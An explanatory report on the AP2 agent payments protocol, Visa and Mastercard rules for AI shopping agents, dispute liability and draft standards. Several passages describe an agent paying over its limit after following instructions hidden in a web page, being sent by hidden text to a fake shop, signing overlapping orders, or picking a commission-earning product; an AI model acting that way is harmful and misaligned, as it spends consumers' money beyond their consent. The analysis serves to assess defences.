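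Suppose a consumer tells an AI agent to buy running shoes for under $120 by Friday, and then goes to work. Under version 0.2 of the protocol, as AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes it, the purchase goes like this:

1. **The consumer signs the limits.** The AI agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for what it may buy and one for how it may pay. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software with no language model, shows them to the consumer. The consumer approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs them.
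2. **The shop signs the cart.** The AI agent finds a pair and puts it in a cart. The shop's signature commits it to the item and the price.
3. **The AI agent signs the order.** It creates two "closed" mandates that fix the item, the shop and the price. It signs them with its own digital key, which the consumer's open mandates name, so that no other program can use them.
4. **The credential provider checks the payment.** This is the service that holds the card details, such as a digital wallet. If the payment is within the consumer's limits, it releases a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for this purchase.
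5. **The shop checks the order.** It compares the cart with the consumer's limits on items and shops. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart, and both send back signed receipts.

The first step can lose some of the consumer's meaning. AP2's standard limit on items is a list of product codes, so "running shoes" has to become, say, twelve models in one size. "Under $120" is easy to convert to a maximum of $119.99. None of the standard limits covers delivery, so "by Friday" becomes a deadline for payment, and shoes paid for on Friday could arrive the following Tuesday. Developers can define new kinds of limit, but a shop must treat the check as failed if its software doesn't recognize the limit.

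Now suppose the shoes cost $117 and shipping adds $8. The AI agent submits a payment of $125, either by mistake or because it followed instructions hidden in a web page. The credential provider must refuse, and the protocol requires it to make this check with ordinary code. It returns a signed error instead of a token, so the AI agent cannot pay. The AI agent can then look for a cheaper pair or ask the consumer to approve $125.

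The shop doesn't need to know the price limit, because the payment mandates go to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the network. This helps the consumer, since a shop that knew the limit might charge $119 for shoes it would have sold for $105. But AP2 lets a shop act as its own payment processor, and a shop that does so could see the limit.

### Purchases with and without the user present

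AP2's first version covered only purchases that the user confirms. The user sees the finished cart and signs the closed mandates directly, so the AI agent can propose the $125 shoes but not buy them. According to the documentation, an ordinary online checkout would often work just as well for these purchases. In April 2026, version 0.2 added purchases made in the user's absence, and Google announced that it had donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards.

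Companies seem to be starting cautiously, by having users approve each purchase. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, for some US subscribers. Chargeflow reports that users approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and pre-approved purchases but hasn't given a date. European rules require authentication to be linked to an exact amount and payee. Approving each purchase fits this requirement, but an open mandate with only a price limit probably does not.

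Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would leave this choice to consumers whose AI agents conclude contracts for them. According to Chargeflow's summary, the consumer could require confirmation of every contract, of some contracts (such as those above a set price), or of none. If a shop pays the AI agent's provider for proposing a purchase, the provider would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation regardless of the setting. AP2's standard limits include no such requirement, so an AI agent that earns a commission on one of the twelve models could choose that model without breaking the mandate.

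### What Visa and Mastercard require

Both networks start by identifying the AI agent, because an unidentified one looks like a criminal's bot. According to FBT Gibbons, an issuer's software may analyze up to 150 pieces of data about an online payment. An AI agent in a data center has no typing rhythm or screen activity, so the software tends to require proof that a human is making the purchase, such as a code sent by text message, and the purchase fails.

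Visa Intelligent Commerce gives each AI agent its own token for the user's card. The user can authenticate an instruction with a passkey, a login key stored on the user's device, and can change or cancel the instruction later. According to PaymentsJournal, Visa's system checks that the agent is acting within the user's settings before passing payment credentials to the shop. A separate Visa protocol lets shops verify an agent's signature, which works at only one shop and for a limited time.

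Mastercard's program, Agent Pay, is similar in outline.

| | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI agents | Validates them and can disqualify a provider | Registers them under a "know your agent" model |
| Card credential | Token specific to one AI agent | Network token for a registered AI agent |
| Spending limits | Visa's system checks the user's settings before payment | Part of the Agent Pay Trust Framework |
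| Public rules that mention AI agents | Yes, section 4.1.23 | Not as of April 2026 |
| Evidence for disputes | Order confirmation, available for at least 120 days | Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of what the user wanted and what the AI agent did |
| Separate dispute process | No | No |

Section 4.1.23 of Visa's rules, in the October 24, 2026 edition, sets duties for an "Agentic Payment Provider." According to Chargeflow's summary, the provider must get the cardholder's consent and verify the cardholder's identity before it stores a card or acts on payment instructions, and each instruction needs an expiration date. The AI agent may use only criteria the cardholder defined. The cardholder can also consent to repeated purchases, which continue until the consent expires or the cardholder changes or cancels it.

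The most consequential provision makes the cardholder responsible for any actions the provider takes, even though the provider has a duty to follow the cardholder's criteria. If the AI agent pays $125 against a $120 limit, the provider has broken Visa's rules, but the cardholder is still responsible for the purchase. Visa can disqualify the provider, but that doesn't refund the extra $5 to the cardholder. PYMNTS reports that a New York enforcement attorney argued instead, at a banking conference in November, that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

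The provision is probably weaker than it sounds. It can help a shop's acquirer in a dispute with the issuer, but it can't override cardholders' rights under Regulation Z. If a thief breaks into the provider's systems and uses the stored tokens, it would also be hard to argue that the theft was an action by the provider.

Mastercard has mostly acted through its programs. It asks for clear user intent, secure credentials and an AI agent that others can verify, but the page listing these conditions doesn't cover liability. On September 30 it announced a score, now being tested in the US, that estimates the likelihood that an AI agent started a payment. The score could help issuers find unregistered AI agents that use ordinary card numbers.

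Suresh's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* gives the view of Worldpay, which processes payments for merchants. If the AI agent authenticated properly and used a valid token, fraud losses generally follow the existing rules for token payments, and the card issuer bears them. If the agent misunderstood an instruction, Suresh finds no clear answer under any card network's framework on who bears the loss. American Express promises to cover cardholders' purchases by registered AI agents, but this doesn't settle what the merchant loses.

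AI agents still make few purchases, according to Hobart-Williams's *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026), so few disputes have tested these rules. But Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

### Standards still in draft

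The FIDO Alliance is working on one format for shops that sell through several AI agents and take several cards, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, a FIDO working group will review and develop both, so neither is a finished FIDO standard. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications behind card payments, published a draft framework for payments by AI agents on September 1, 2026, and took comments until the end of that month. EMVCo may next consider a marker that identifies these payments as they pass from shop to bank.

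*Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) describes an alliance of about two dozen firms that wants to standardize authorization for AI agents. Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payment company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026). These efforts could produce one standard or several competing ones.

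### What a signed mandate proves

According to Chargeflow, US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that audit trails show what really happened when an AI agent is involved. A signed mandate settles some disputes. A consumer who set a $120 limit can use it to prove that, and it is evidence against a consumer who falsely claims a lower limit after the purchase.

But a mandate can't show that the AI agent chose what the consumer wanted. Suppose the mandate lists twelve shoe models in size 9 for a consumer who wears size 8, and the consumer approves the list without noticing. The AI agent buys a pair for $110 before Friday from a reputable shop. Every check passes, and the signed record becomes the shop's best evidence against the consumer. The same would happen if the consumer wanted road shoes and the list included trail shoes.

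The problem gets worse as product lists get longer. A consumer can read one product name carefully, but an AI agent needs many options to find a bargain, and few people will check forty product codes on a phone. A useful approval screen would show the size, the type of shoe and the return policy in plain words, and highlight anything the consumer hadn't asked for.

A mandate's value as evidence also depends on who signs it. Under AP2, either the user signs with a digital credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank, or the AI agent's provider shows the user the mandate and signs it with its own key. The second method is simpler to set up, but it proves only that the provider recorded the user's approval. If the user denies having approved the mandate, the main evidence comes from a company that may be at fault.

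The issuing bank may receive the payment mandate, which shows the price limit, but the checkout mandate, which shows the items, stays with the shop and the AI agent. To investigate the size 9 shoes, the bank would have to request the checkout mandate from one of them, and the protocol doesn't yet include an automated way to do so. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also leaves open how long anyone must keep the mandates and how a network should use them in a dispute.

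Visa's 120-day retention period for order confirmations may be too short to cover a dispute. A charge might first appear on a statement 30 days after the purchase. The cardholder then has 60 days to dispute it under Regulation Z, and the issuer can take up to 90 more to resolve the dispute, for a total of 180 days. A shop that expects disputes should keep its own copies of order confirmations for longer than 120 days.

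### Whether the chooser also enforces the limit

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model in the system as a potential attacker. That is a sensible starting point for separation of duties. The AI agent chooses the shoes, but ordinary software at the credential provider and the shop enforces the limits. In the $125 case this works even if an outsider has full control of the AI agent. (The documentation describes threats and countermeasures, which isn't the same as testing them against real attackers.)

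The separation is weaker in three places. The first is the shop's check of the items. Suppose the consumer's mandate doesn't restrict the AI agent to named shops, and hidden text sends it to a fake one. The fake shop signs a cart with one of the twelve product codes at $119, then checks and approves the cart itself. The credential provider sees a price within the limit and releases the token. The consumer can dispute the charge when no shoes arrive, but none of the checks would have stopped the payment. A list of permitted shops would have stopped it, but the agent could then miss bargains at other shops.

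The second is repeated use of one mandate. A hijacked AI agent could sign orders with three shops at once, each for $119, and spend $357 under a mandate meant for one pair of shoes. AP2 forbids this but makes the AI agent's own software responsible for preventing it. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping orders but don't have to. A credential provider could close the gap by accepting only one order per mandate, much as a broker's daily cap has to count pending orders. AP2's budget limit requires a running total, but it is meant for mandates that allow several purchases.

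The third weakness is that one company can play several or all of the roles. An AI company could write the mandate, show it to the user, sign it, store the card and check the limit. Its checking software would still be separate from its language model, so it would catch most of the model's mistakes, but not a fault in the company's own systems. The company would also be checking purchases that may earn it a commission. Visa's arrangement is better in this respect because Visa checks the user's limits and has no part in choosing the shoes. Under AP2, the user gets similar protection if their bank or an independent wallet acts as credential provider.

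A consumer's right to a refund comes from consumer law and the card networks' dispute rules, not from the mandate. AP2 also works with other kinds of payment, including x402, a protocol for paying in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value. FBT Gibbons points out that x402 has no mechanism for consumers, banks or shops to reverse a payment. If the $119 went to the fake shop through x402, it would be very hard to recover, even if every signature were valid. A consumer can avoid this by limiting the mandate to one credit card, a standard option in AP2.
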